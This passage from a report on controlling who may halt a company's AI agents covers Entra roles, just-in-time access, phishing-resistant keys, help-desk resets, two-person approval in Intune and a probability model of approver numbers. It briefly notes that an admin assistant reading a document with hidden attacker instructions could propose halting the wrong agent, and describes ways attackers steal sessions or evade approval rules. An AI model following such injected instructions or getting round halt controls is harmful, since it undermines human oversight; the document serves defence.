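Microsoft has also created a narrow role, the Entra SOC Identity Responder, for security analysts who deal with compromised user accounts. Responders can disable an account, end its sessions and reset its password (Asböck, 2026, *New admin role in Microsoft Entra*). A company can restrict each responder to one part of the organisation. Responders can't act on administrators' accounts (*Privileged Roles Permissions*, 2026), so an intruder with an analyst's login can't lock out the people who would stop them. However, analysts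 also can't shut down an administrator's account when they find an intruder in it, so someone with a higher role has to be on call. Responders can also re-enable accounts, so the role doesn't separate halting from restarting.

People with halt authority also need to know when to consult the agent's owner. Microsoft advises administrators to stop an agent first and tell its owner afterwards if there is an active security threat or a policy breach. If the agent is misbehaving but poses no security risk, Microsoft advises them to contact the owner first and stop the agent only if it is doing active harm. Contacting the owner first is sensible in these cases because the owner usually knows best what depends on the agent.

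A small company may have only two people to both halt agents and assign roles. It can still give each person a separate account for each task, with different login keys, so that an attacker who takes over one account doesn't get both powers.

### Limiting reach and duration

Each role should cover as few agents as possible. To stop one published Foundry application, for example, an administrator needs the Foundry Owner role only for that application. Microsoft advises against assigning such roles across a whole subscription, which may contain many projects.

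The company can also limit how long people hold a power. Under just-in-time access, a permission is off until someone requests it, and it switches off again after a limited period. Microsoft's version, Privileged Identity Management, works as follows:

1. An administrator makes an employee eligible for a role, over chosen targets and, if the company wishes, between chosen dates. The employee can't use the role yet.
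2. When the employee needs the role, they request it and choose how long to hold it. The company sets the maximum, between one and 24 hours, and can require a reason and a second login factor.
3. If the role requires approval, the chosen approvers receive an email and can allow or refuse the request.
4. The role switches off when the time runs out, and the employee must request it again.

Suppose an administrator needs the Global Administrator role for two hours a week. If they hold it permanently, anyone who steals their login has the role for all 168 hours. With just-in-time access, the account has the role for only those two hours. A thief could still request the role in the administrator's name, so the request also needs protection.

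Compass Security (2026), which tests companies' defences, recommends granting access to the most powerful roles for two to four hours at a time and requiring approval for every request. For roles that service-desk staff use all day, it suggests 10 to 12 hours without approval. If approvers had to answer dozens of routine requests, they would soon start approving them without reading them.

Requiring approval can delay an urgent halt. In Microsoft's system, approvers have 24 hours to respond to a request, and a company can't change that limit, according to *Week in brief* (2026). A runaway agent could do a lot of damage in that time. The person on duty should instead be able to switch on a narrow, reversible halt role at the start of a shift, without approval. The company can still require approval for roles that can delete agents or halt all of them.

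Approval rules can also lock everyone out. Microsoft warns that this happens if every top administrator has to request their role, the requests need approval, and nobody has chosen approvers. The default approvers are top administrators whose roles are already active, and in this case there are none. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers and keeping emergency accounts.

An approver who makes a colleague a Global Administrator for four hours approves the role without seeing the commands that follow. Just-in-time access also doesn't stop an insider who has a legitimate reason to hold the role. Bahtiyar Duysak had such a reason when he deactivated Donald Trump's account during a shift.

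### Stolen sessions

Just-in-time access is weaker than it looks against a thief who has stolen a session. After someone logs in, their browser or app keeps a token so they don't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can act as that person. Compass Security reports that some Microsoft tokens stay valid for up to 90 days unless the company shortens the limit, and that a thief can keep renewing them.

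If the employee has already used a second factor in the stolen session, Microsoft's system may not ask for it again, so the thief can switch on the role. Otherwise, the thief can wait for the employee to switch on the role, then use the stolen session to get a new token that includes it.

Companies can require a fresh login every time someone requests a role. Compass Security says this would have prevented the attack in which the thief waits, and would have made it much harder for a thief to activate the role directly. But the system doesn't ask again within about five minutes of a login, so a thief who acts quickly may still succeed. Microsoft also warns that once a role is active, its holder can use it from other sessions and devices, so it is safer to add a second rule that checks every login by someone with an active role, for example by allowing only company-managed computers.

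Anyone who can edit these rules can remove them. They can also block colleagues from activating their roles, which could make an urgent halt fail. Microsoft advises companies to treat these people as highly privileged, even though they may have no direct power over agents.

A company can also check a person's identity again when they give a dangerous command. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes such a system at Google. In one example, an administrator looks up basic facts that an experienced employee would know, then issues a rapid series of risky commands. The system stops the commands and asks the administrator to touch a security key. This would block a thief who has only a stolen session, but not a dishonest administrator who has their own key.

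### Why a hardware key resists imitation websites

Twitter's second factor failed in 2020 because it verified the employee but not the website. A one-time code works no matter who enters it, so an attacker can use a code that an employee types into a fake site. A prompt on the employee's phone has the same weakness, because an employee who has just tried to log in on a fake site expects a prompt and approves the attacker's login, thinking it is their own.

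Some apps ask employees to enter a number on their phone that is shown on the login page. This helps against login prompts the employee didn't initiate, but an imitation page can copy the number from the real one. NIST counts a method as phishing-resistant only if it protects people who don't notice the imitation, and it excludes methods that rely on someone typing in a code. Mandiant's *Defending Against UNC3944* (2025), advice from Google's incident-response business about a group known for fooling help desks, is therefore too generous in giving this method as an example of phishing-resistant authentication.

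A hardware key meets NIST's standard because it ties each login to the website's domain name, the main part of its address. When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates a secret for that domain. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the browser passes it to the key along with the domain the browser is actually connected to. The key then signs the number with the secret for that domain. An imitation site has a different domain, so the key has no matching secret and produces nothing the attacker can use. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because the number changes at every login.

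NIST considers the smart cards issued to US government staff even stronger, because they tie the login to one particular encrypted connection. This protects the login even if an attacker has obtained a certificate that makes an imitation site look genuine to the browser. But for a company that still uses codes, the important step is to move to keys of either kind.

Some login keys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, which is convenient, but an intruder who gets into the account may be able to copy the key too. NIST's highest security level requires keys that can't leave the device. People who can halt many agents at once should use a separate hardware key, ideally one that requires a touch for every login, which makes it harder for malware on the computer to use the key unnoticed.

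The company also has to switch off older authentication methods, because an attacker who can ask for a text-message code instead of a hardware key will do so. Mandiant advises companies to stop administrators from registering or using these methods, even if other staff still can.

### When someone loses their key

A hardware key offers little protection if the help desk will replace it for any caller with a convincing story. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports that in several recent incidents, attackers persuaded support staff to reset a second factor or register the attackers' own devices.

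The usual defence is to hang up and call the employee back on the number in the company's records. HHS, the US health department, warns that an attacker may claim to be too busy to take the call. Staff should refuse the request if that happens. The call can also reach the attacker instead of the employee. Cipher's *Scattered Spider* notes that criminals sometimes persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card they control.

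Help-desk staff shouldn't rely on recognising a voice. In a survey cited by HHS in 2024, one in four of 7,000 people had encountered a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had. NIST bars voice comparison as a way to log in. Staff shouldn't rely on personal details either, because according to Mandiant, attackers often know an employee's date of birth and part of their social security number.

HHS also suggests contacting the employee's supervisor. This helps only if the help desk looks up the supervisor's number itself and the supervisor has spoken to the employee. Mandiant recommends checking identity over live video, which is harder to fake than a voice. Meeting in person is safer still, and HHS reports that some hospitals already require it. Requiring it for thousands of staff would be a burden, but it is reasonable for the ten or twenty people who can halt a company's agents.

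A waiting period gives the real employee time to read the recovery notice that NIST requires, and to object. Without one, the attacker could halt every agent before the employee saw the notice.

For anyone with halt authority, a company could combine these checks:

1. The help desk ends the call and rings the number that was on file before the request.
2. The employee's manager, whom the help desk contacts independently, speaks to the employee and confirms the loss.
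3. A member of staff checks the employee's identity in person, or over live video if they can't travel.
4. A second administrator approves the reset, as Push Security recommends for administrators' accounts.
5. The system notifies the employee at every address on file and restores ordinary access, but leaves halt authority switched off for 24 hours.

The wait is acceptable only if someone else can halt agents in the meantime. The company can also make resets rarer by giving each person two hardware keys, one of which they store safely. NIST recommends at least two separate ways to log in for this reason. If the company thinks an attack is under way, it should turn off automated resets and have staff check every request.

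Ordinary help-desk workers, who would otherwise hold halt authority indirectly, should not be able to reset these accounts at all.

### Employees and contractors who leave

NIST requires services to cancel a person's login factors promptly once they are no longer eligible for an account. This can be too late for halt authority, because someone may decide to do harm while still employed.

When a company dismisses someone, it should remove all of their access during the meeting where it tells them. The employee may find out from an error message if the company does this earlier, and an angry employee has hours to act if it waits until the end of the day. The company should also collect their laptop at the meeting, since Davis Lu deleted data from his on the day he had to return it.

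An employee who resigns may need ordinary access for weeks to hand over their work, but they rarely need halt authority, which a colleague can take over the day they give notice. Some honest employees will feel insulted by this transfer. It helps if the same rule applies to everyone who holds the role, so that nobody has to judge who seems resentful. The rule can't stop an employee who does damage before resigning.

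Contractors are harder to track because their employer may move them to another client without telling the platform. The platform should therefore set an end date when it assigns a contractor a role. In Microsoft's system, a Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator must approve any extension. The contract should also require the employer to report departures at once, since contractors often leave before the end date.

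Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Roles to Manage AI* recommends reviewing role assignments every quarter. These reviews help find employees who changed teams and kept their old powers, but they are too slow for people who leave, because someone who left could keep their role for up to three months before anyone noticed.

Closing an account doesn't cancel everything its owner created. Sudhish Ramesh got back into Cisco's servers months after he resigned, using a key that still worked. The company should take each power in its inventory and look for other ways in which the leaver could still use it:

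- Staff should revoke the leaver's tokens and every access key the leaver created or could read. Mandiant also advises companies to search documents and spreadsheets for shared passwords. Staff should change any password the leaver knew, because they can't revoke one person's memory of it.
- The service that issues digital certificates should have records of each one. Staff should look for certificates in the leaver's name and any that the leaver requested for another account.
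- A former AI Administrator may have added a credential to an agent. Staff should compare each agent's credentials with those its owner expects, and cancel the rest.
- Programs may still run on a schedule under the leaver's account or with code the leaver wrote. A second developer should read the code before the company moves it to another account.
- A former Global Administrator may have raised their own access to Microsoft's cloud resources. Microsoft explains that staff must remove two things separately: the roles the administrator took on particular resources, and the broad access that let them assign those roles.

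The leaver may also own agents that other people depend on. According to a reply to *AI agent ownership change* (Feldborg, 2026) on Microsoft's customer forum, only an AI Administrator or Global Administrator can transfer an agent to someone else. The company should arrange the transfer before the owner's last day, while they can still explain what the agent does.

Permissions alone may not show everyone who has been managing an agent. Microsoft recommends checking the activity log, which records who has recently acted on the resources behind a Foundry agent. When an employee leaves, the company should search the log for their name, especially during the notice period, and watch for new access keys.

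If nobody knows what a key is for, staff should disable it before deleting it. If an important program then fails, they can restore the key, find out who needs it and replace it with a new one. If they suspect that the person who left has a copy, they should cancel the key at once and accept the disruption.

### Assistants that act for an administrator

Programs can hold halt authority too. Some help an administrator give commands, while others decide on a halt themselves.

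In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) made the Microsoft 365 Admin agent available to everyone with one of Entra's built-in administrator roles. Administrators type requests to this assistant in ordinary language. It can use only the permissions the administrator already has, and it must ask for confirmation before changing anything. According to Topedia's *The Microsoft 365 Admin Agent is now a Microsoft-managed agent*, it can block other agents, so an administrator can halt an agent by asking the assistant to block it.

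This might save time for someone who doesn't know where to find the right command, but Tobias Asböck, who wrote the Topedia review, tried for ten minutes to get the first version to change a phone number and failed. In an emergency, staff should use the command they have practised.

The confirmation step guards against some mistakes, but it is not a two-person rule, because the same administrator makes and confirms the request. It also depends on the administrator reading the proposal. The assistant could propose blocking the wrong agent if it misunderstands a request or reads a document in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and an administrator in a hurry might agree.

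A wrongful halt of this kind would be hard to investigate because the logs record the administrator, not the assistant, and don't show whether the administrator chose which agent to halt or accepted the assistant's suggestion. The company should keep the conversation alongside the log if it can. A company can block the assistant, but Asböck found that it can't limit the assistant to selected administrators. Microsoft said in its notice that companies could do this, so customers should check.

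An agent can also hold an administrator role itself. Microsoft allows this in Entra but blocks many of the most powerful roles, and administrators can't grant agents any permission on the blocked list. This restriction is wise because an agent that could assign roles could give any other power to itself or to an attacker who had deceived it. Microsoft says the list will change, so a company should keep its own list of roles that no agent may hold.

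### Programs that decide on a halt

The best argument for letting a program halt agents without human approval is speed, since an AI agent can delete thousands of files in the time it takes a person to read an alert. In an example from Microsoft, security software disables a compromised account during an attack, before an analyst has looked at the incident.

Valente and Zalewski make the same argument for Google. They write that its older systems struggle to authorise tens of millions of machine actions per second, far too many for people to review. Their design checks each action against what the person or agent should be working on. If something looks wrong, it can require an explanation, a manager's approval or the touch of a security key. For more serious risks, it can withdraw some or all of the user's access.

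In one example, an agent that is allowed to read sales reports tries to open a confidential strategy document. The system asks the person using the agent to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. The person does not, and a slower analysis finds signs that they are trying to take data out of the company, so the system cuts off their access. Valente and Zalewski expect people to review only a tiny percentage of these decisions and software to make the rest alone. In some cases, though, only the security team could restore access, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

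The paper presents a vision for the industry and reports no measured error rates. Even a very accurate program would make mistakes at this scale. Suppose a program checks each of 400 agents once an hour and wrongly halts an agent in one of every 10,000 checks. It would make 9,600 checks and cause about one wrongful halt a day. That may be tolerable if someone can restart the agent within minutes, but not if the halt deletes it.

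An attacker can also try to make a harmless agent look dangerous to the program, or a dangerous one look harmless. Google's design uses personnel and project records to judge what each user should be doing. Someone who can edit those records could remove a colleague's assignment, making the colleague's agent appear to read files without a reason. They could also add a false assignment to hide their own agent's misuse of data. A clerk who updates project records would therefore have some influence over halts, perhaps without knowing it.

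Employees who configure the program can also halt any agent it can halt, so the company should give them the same hardware keys, time limits and recovery checks as anyone else who can halt that many agents.

The company can limit what the program may do and still keep most of the benefit of its speed. It can let the program suspend agents but not delete them, and let only a person decide to restart them. It can also cap the number of agents the program may halt in an hour and alert the person on duty when the program reaches the cap. A low cap could leave dangerous agents running during a real attack, so that person needs the authority to halt the rest. The program should run under its own account, so that the logs distinguish its halts from those that people order. That account should not be able to raise the cap.

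## Requiring a second person before a halt takes effect

An administrator with a hardware key and a properly assigned role can still halt the wrong agent, by mistake or out of spite. Under a two-person rule, that administrator (the initiator) can only request the halt, and a colleague (the approver) can refuse it.

The two-person rule comes from work in which one person's error or malice could be catastrophic or very expensive. The US military requires two authorised people to be present for any work on a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the control centres for its land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks often divide the combination to a vault between two employees, and have one clerk enter a large payment and another release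 it.

A bank usually loses little if a payment waits an hour for the second clerk, but a company can't afford to delay every halt.

### What the standards cover

NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1 Security and Privacy Controls* includes a control requiring dual authorisation for privileged commands, but each organisation chooses which commands it covers. A company could follow this control fully and still let one person halt all its agents. A separate, more specific control requires two people to approve moving or deleting the audit records (logs of who did what) that an organisation has chosen to protect. This matters for halts because someone who can delete logs without a second person's approval can hide a wrongful halt.

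NIST suggests rotating the duties so that the same two people don't always work together, which makes collusion harder. It used to say, in wording reproduced by the security company Tenable, that organisations do not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. It now tells them to consider the risk instead. The newer advice suits halts better, because a blanket exemption would let an initiator avoid the second person by calling the halt urgent.

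*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, builds on NIST's control. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a level of protection meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The standard emphasizes operations that involve the most sensitive models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. When an operation involves a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), at least one of the two people must have passed the strictest of five levels of staff vetting. Software should enforce the two-person rule, either through an approval system or by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone.

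The draft's guidance on dual authorisation doesn't mention halting. But the standard is meant to keep models available as well as secret, so a developer could reasonably add shutting down or deleting a protected model to its own list of actions that require two people.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it already used two-party control for model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. As Anthropic describes it, this control covers access to weights but not the power to halt a model. The company also requires extra reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure, and these reviews might catch an employee who tried to stop a model by altering the code around it.

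Laboratories have good reason to treat weights and halts differently. A laboratory can't undo the theft of its weights, but it can usually restart a model it has stopped, and it may need to stop a dangerous one quickly. This reasoning doesn't extend to deleting the only copy of a model, which also can't be undone.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a more strictly worded two-person check for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for this category of high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026.

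The article's wording would suit a company's own rule on halting agents, though the article itself is about something else. The article requires two people, whereas CISA's advice after the Stryker attack called only for a second account. The two people must also verify the match separately, so one can't just repeat what the other has said.

### How Intune's Multi Admin Approval works

Intune, the console that attackers used to erase Stryker's devices, has a two-person rule called Multi Admin Approval. CISA had recommended it in March 2025, a year before that attack. The feature protects changes to devices and their software, not AI agents in general, but it shows how such a rule works in a widely used product. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the process:

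1. An administrator creates an access policy. It covers one type of change, such as wiping, retiring and deleting devices, and names a group of approvers. A second administrator has to approve the policy, and the first then completes it.
2. When someone tries to wipe a device, Intune asks for a written reason and holds the command.
3. A member of the approver group reads the request and approves or rejects it. Nobody can approve their own request, including a Global Administrator.
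4. The initiator returns to the request and selects "Complete", and Intune carries out the command.
5. If nobody takes the request further within three days, it expires and the initiator has to submit it again.

The final click lets the initiator reconsider, which is useful before a deletion. It is less useful for an urgent halt, because the agent keeps running if the initiator has stepped away from the computer. A company designing its own system could let a reversible halt take effect as soon as the approver agrees, and keep the final click for deletions.

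Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests. Microsoft advises initiators to contact approvers directly if a request is urgent. In March 2026 an administrator complained on Microsoft's forum about the lack of notifications, and Microsoft (2026) replied that it was investigating a way to send them. Plentics' *Intune Multi Admin Approval*, a guide from August, says there was still no email notification. *Multi Admin Approval in Intune* (Reinhard, 2026) suggests building a program that monitors Intune's log and messages the approvers when a request appears.

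Without notifications, a request can sit unread until it is too late. Approvers who regularly get calls from colleagues asking for approval will also find nothing odd about such a call from an attacker. An automatic notice lets them open the request without relying on the caller, though they still have to check that the request is genuine.

The system also accepts only one pending request for each object. An intruder with permission to submit requests might file a harmless one to block a genuine request for the same object until someone rejects the first. A request to halt an AI agent should never have to wait behind another request.

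Mistakes in setting up the approver group can leave a company with no working approvers. Intune accepts only a security group but gives no error if an administrator chooses another kind. The group must also have its own Intune role, or Intune will periodically remove its members. A company might not discover these problems until an attack, so it should send a test request after every change to the group.

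Requiring approvers to hold a role can also cause a deadlock. One type of access policy requires approval for changes to roles. If a company turns it on before giving the approver group its role, assigning that role needs approval, but nobody can approve it yet. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the policy, wait three to five minutes, assign the role and then create the policy again. It is easier to set up the approvers and all the other policies first.

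### One person with two accounts

Intune checks that two accounts took part, but one person may control both. Many administrators have an everyday account and another for privileged work. If one account can request a halt and the other can approve it, the administrator can carry out the halt alone.

An intruder with enough privileges can create the second account needed for approval. McMurry (2026), in *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed*, argues that someone with a Global Administrator's login could add an account, make it an approver and approve their own wipe, so Multi Admin Approval would delay such an attacker by perhaps five minutes.

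Reinhard agrees that the feature gives no protection against a compromised Global Administrator, but writes that it would have stopped the Stryker attack. That would be true only if the attackers could not make themselves Global Administrators, and Stryker's March statements don't establish whether they could. Perez (2026) writes in *Hardening Intune* that in most attacks of this kind, the intruder takes over an Intune administrator's account and then creates a new Global Administrator. If this happened at Stryker, an approval requirement would probably have delayed the attackers by a few minutes, which would have helped only if somebody had been watching.

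The best protection is to make it hard for one person to create or appoint an approver. For the Global Administrator role, Perez recommends just-in-time access for at most an hour, with approval from a small group of senior staff. The approvers should also be different people from the administrators who run Intune day to day.

A company that builds its own approval system can also record which employee owns each account and reject any approval in which the initiator and approver are the same employee. It can make new approvers wait a day before their first approval and notify the existing approvers as soon as one is added. The existing approvers would then know about an intruder's new account for 24 hours before the intruder could approve anything with it.

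McMurry also proposes an automatic circuit breaker. If someone uses an account to wipe five or more devices in 15 minutes, the system would end every session of that account and of any account that had recently activated a privileged role. This could limit the damage even if an intruder had obtained a valid approval for every wipe. A similar limit on halts would protect AI agents, but it could also lock out an honest administrator who was halting a group of compromised agents. The system should therefore alert a colleague who can halt the remaining agents.

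### Other routes to the same result

CISA's advice covers scripts, configurations and roles as well as the wipe command, since an attacker could use any of these instead of a wipe. Each Intune policy protects only one type of change, so a company needs several to follow this advice. Perez would also protect apps and compliance policies.

A company that turned on every available policy might still have had a gap. The administrator who complained about notifications also pointed out that no policy covered Autopilot Reset, which removes a user's files and apps from a Windows computer so that someone else can use it. The administrator wrote that resetting devices in bulk could do as much damage as wiping them in bulk.

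Until June 2026, programs could also avoid the approval step. Many companies use software that logs in to Intune with its own credentials, for example to keep apps up to date, and Multi Admin Approval applied only to changes made with a person's login. Anyone who stole the credentials of a program with permission to wipe devices could wipe them without an approver. Patch My PC, which sells software for updating apps, reports that Microsoft closed this gap in the week of June 22. Microsoft says Intune now blocks a program's change to a protected resource until an administrator approves it, and that programs can't approve requests.

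The new rule interrupted automatic updates, so Microsoft lets companies exempt chosen programs if a second administrator agrees. Patch My PC tells its customers to exempt its software, which is reasonable because approvers would otherwise have to review dozens of routine updates. But someone who steals the exempt program's credentials could send malicious software to the company's computers without a second person's approval. The company should exempt the program only from the policy on apps, never from the one on wiping devices, and guard its credentials as carefully as an administrator's.

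AI agents can be halted in even more ways, which the company can find in its inventory of halting powers. If two powers have the same reach and are equally hard to reverse, they should have the same approval requirement.

If halting 20 agents at once requires approval, a worker could also get around the rule by halting them one at a time. The system should count all the agents each person halts within, say, an hour, and require approval once the total reaches the limit.

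If an agent platform has no approval feature for a particular command, the company can move the permission from its staff to a small program that acts only when two people have agreed. This works only if no administrator can still give the command directly. The program's credentials become a target, and a second developer must review every change to its code, since one altered line could remove the approval check.

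### Switching off the rule

The employee who rewrote Grok's instructions in 2025 bypassed an existing review process. One person can also bypass a two-person rule if they can turn it off, halt the agents and turn it back on.

Intune partly protects against this. A second administrator must approve each new policy and each exemption for a program. However, Microsoft tells administrators to end the deadlock by deleting the policy on role changes, and its instructions do not mention a second approval. If one administrator can delete that policy alone, an attacker could do the same to remove the protection. A company should check this on a test policy before relying on the feature.

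Any change to the rule's own settings should also require a second person's approval, including changes to the list of approvers, the exemptions and the number of agents that a person may halt alone. This applies whether the change makes the rule stricter or looser, because someone who wanted to keep a dangerous agent running could require approval for every halt and then remove the approvers.

A company can also delay changes to these settings by a day and notify all approvers. An approver who was tricked into agreeing, or whose account was stolen, then has time to object. The logs should be on a separate system that the people who run the agents can't alter.

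### Approvers who do not check

Hospitals have long used second checks, and many require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, three of them high-quality. Only one of those three found fewer errors when a second nurse checked. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another found no association between double-checking and errors, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule.

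Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors or harm, but they didn't show that it doesn't work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices article *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* likewise says that the review clearly shows a lack of good studies, and recommends that hospitals keep using independent checks judiciously.

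In a later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving medicines to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but it was rarely independent. Most checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse had information from the first that could influence the result. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

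Approval screens can prime people in the same way. In Intune, the approver opens a request by clicking on the initiator's written reason, so they read the argument for the change before its details. For a halt, the approver should first see which agent would stop, what it has been doing and who depends on it. They can then decide which rule the agent has broken, if any, and compare their answer with the initiator's.

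In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) began testing AI recommendations within Multi Admin Approval. When someone asks to deploy a Windows PowerShell script, an AI agent can assess the risk and suggest a decision, and the suggestion appears in the list of requests. This could help an approver who struggles to read a long script. But an approver who sees the suggestion first may simply follow it, so it would be better to show it only after they have recorded their own view.

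Nurses also skip checks altogether. In the studies that Zhao and colleagues cite, the share of doses that received the required check ranged from about half to almost all. Nurses skipped checks because they were interrupted or short of time, had no colleague available, or thought the risk was low. Software can prevent skipping by blocking an action until someone approves it, but the approver can still click "approve" without reading the request.

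Companies can reduce careless approvals by asking for fewer of them. If only large or permanent halts need a second person, the approver may get just a few requests a month and has reason to take each one seriously. Companies can also check how quickly approvers respond, since someone who has approved 50 requests in a row, each within five seconds, is probably not reading them. To test whether approvers are reading requests, a company can occasionally send one that gives an obviously bad reason for deleting a harmless test agent.

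The hospital studies can't settle whether a company should use a two-person rule, because the nurses in them were checking for honest mistakes, and a company's rule also has to restrain people who mean harm. The rule forces a malicious worker to show the request to a colleague and leave a record of it, which may deter some people even if the colleague is not very attentive.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear facilities, that extra protection can make a system less safe. A single cause may defeat several protections at once, people may work less carefully because they expect others to catch the problem, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. His argument doesn't show how often this happens, but it fits what researchers have seen in hospitals. Zhao and colleagues warn that two nurses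 may each pay less attention when it is unclear who is responsible for what.

A halt could go wrong if the initiator acts hastily because a colleague will check the request, and the colleague approves it assuming the initiator had a good reason. Making each person responsible for different facts helps. The initiator could confirm what the agent did, and the approver could confirm that the request names the right agent and that the rules allow a halt. If the halt later proves wrongful, the company can see which confirmation was wrong.

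### Collusion and orders from above

Two people who agree to misuse the system can satisfy the rule. Bribing more than one worker is realistic, since the consultants in the Amazon case allegedly paid at least ten. Any member of Intune's approver group can answer a request, so the initiator can ask a friend in the group to approve it. Adding approvers makes it easier to find someone for an urgent halt but also gives the initiator more potential accomplices.

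NIST's suggestion to rotate duties helps, but colluders who know the schedule can wait until they are on duty together. It is safer for the system to choose an available approver at random, preferably from another team. If an approver rejects a request, the next approver should see the rejection and the reasons. Otherwise the initiator could keep resubmitting it until it reached a friend. Approvers still need to understand what the agents do, so the system can't choose from the company's whole staff.

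An executive with authority over both people can defeat the rule without bribing either of them. Suppose a department head tells two employees to halt an agent that has been reporting the department's mistakes. Both may obey because they fear for their jobs, and the log will show a valid request and approval. Hospitals have a milder version of this problem, since junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

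The approver should not report to the person who wants the halt, and the request should name whoever ordered it. An approver who is unsure needs the right to refuse and refer the request to someone outside the department, such as the company's chief lawyer or a board member. This right offers little protection if whoever ordered the halt decides the approver's pay or promotion.

Many orders from executives are legitimate. A company may retire an agent because it costs too much, and an approver shouldn't block that decision just because they disagree with it. The approver's job is to check that the executive has authority over the agent, that the request names the right agent, and that people who depend on it have had notice.

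No internal rule will restrain an owner who can dismiss the approvers and rewrite the rules. Customers who depend on the company's agents can partly protect themselves by contract, for example by requiring a copy of the agent's data and notice before a planned halt.

### Deciding which actions need two people

Whether a halt should need a second person's approval depends mainly on how widely its effects spread, whether it can be reversed and how much harm a delay could do. One person should be able to suspend a single agent if it can resume without loss. Requiring a second person justifies the delay when the halt is permanent, affects many agents or affects other organisations. There may sometimes be no time to get approval before stopping a dangerous agent, so the company also needs an emergency procedure.

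For the hypothetical company with 400 agents, this rule would change most of the eight powers in its inventory. One person could still block a published application or quarantine an agent at the gateway, because each command affects only one agent and staff can easily reverse it. The other six powers would need two people, whereas only the spending limit does now. A Global Administrator could no longer halt all 400 agents alone, unless they could also appoint an approver or change the rule.

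If the record gives a safety reason for a halt, two people should agree before the agent restarts, and the approver should not be the person who ordered the halt. One person can decide to restart an agent that was halted by accident.

The table applies these principles to the most common actions. A company should adjust it for its own agents, especially if interrupting them could injure someone.

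| Action | People needed | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Halts** | | |
| Suspend one agent that can resume without loss | One | The system tells the agent's owner at once |
| Suspend an agent that protects people, such as one that monitors hospital alarms | Two | An interruption could cause injuries |
| Suspend more than a set number of agents within an hour | Two | Separate commands count towards the same total |
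| Halt an agent that other organisations use | Two | The approver checks which customers it would affect |
| Delete an agent or a blueprint | Two | Recovery may be slow or impossible |
| Empty the recycle bin | Two | Only after a waiting period |
| Suspend agents automatically, within an hourly cap | None | A person decides whether to restart them |
| **Restarts** | | |
| Restart an agent after an accidental halt or a program's false alarm | One | Someone other than the agent's owner checks that there was no danger |
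| Restart an agent after a halt for safety reasons | Two | The approver did not order the halt |
| **Changes to policies and permissions** | | |
| Switch on a narrow, reversible halt role for a shift | One | The company has already made the person eligible |
| Assign a role that can delete agents or halt all of them | Two | The holder could do great damage |
| Reset the login of someone with halt authority | Two | A caller may be impersonating them |
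| Change an agent's standing instructions | Two | New instructions could make it refuse all work |
| Change when a program halts agents, or raise its cap | Two | One edit could halt many agents |
| Change the approvers, exemptions or limits, or switch off the two-person rule | Two | All approvers receive notice before the change takes effect |
| Move or delete the logs | Two | One person could otherwise hide a wrongful halt |

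## Setting the number of approvers and providing for emergencies

A company with a two-person rule still has to decide how many employees to authorize. If it authorizes only two, a runaway agent can keep going while one of them is on a flight. If it authorizes fifty, an attacker can try all fifty and needs to win over only two. A simple probability calculation shows how each risk depends on the size of the group and how many members must agree.

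### Compromised people and unreachable people

Suppose that *n* people hold halt authority and *k* of them, including the initiator, must agree before a halt takes effect. Two probabilities describe each person:

- *c* is the probability that the person is compromised at some point in a given period, here a year. Someone is compromised if an attacker has their login, if an attacker has bribed or deceived them, or if they want to do harm themselves.
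- *a* is the probability that the person is reachable in time when an emergency arises.

The model treats all *n* people as alike and assumes that one person's compromise or absence has no bearing on anyone else's. It also makes the cautious assumption that compromised people will cooperate. A wrongful halt is then possible if at least *k* people are compromised:

$$P_{\text{wrongful}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, c^{\,i}\,(1-c)^{\,n-i}$$

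A justified halt fails if fewer than *k* people are reachable:

$$P_{\text{failed}} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i}\, a^{\,i}\,(1-a)^{\,n-i}$$

In the sum for wrongful halts, *i* is the number of compromised people, and in the sum for failed halts it is the number of reachable people. $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*.

This example uses five people, with *c* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.8. If two must agree, a halt fails when nobody is reachable (probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032) or when only one person is (probability 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0064), for a total of about 0.67%. The table gives the results when one, two or three approvals are required. Its last column adds a 0.5% chance of a single event that compromises everyone.

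| People who must agree (*k*) | Halt fails, per emergency | Wrongful halt possible, per year | Wrongful halt possible, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.098% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

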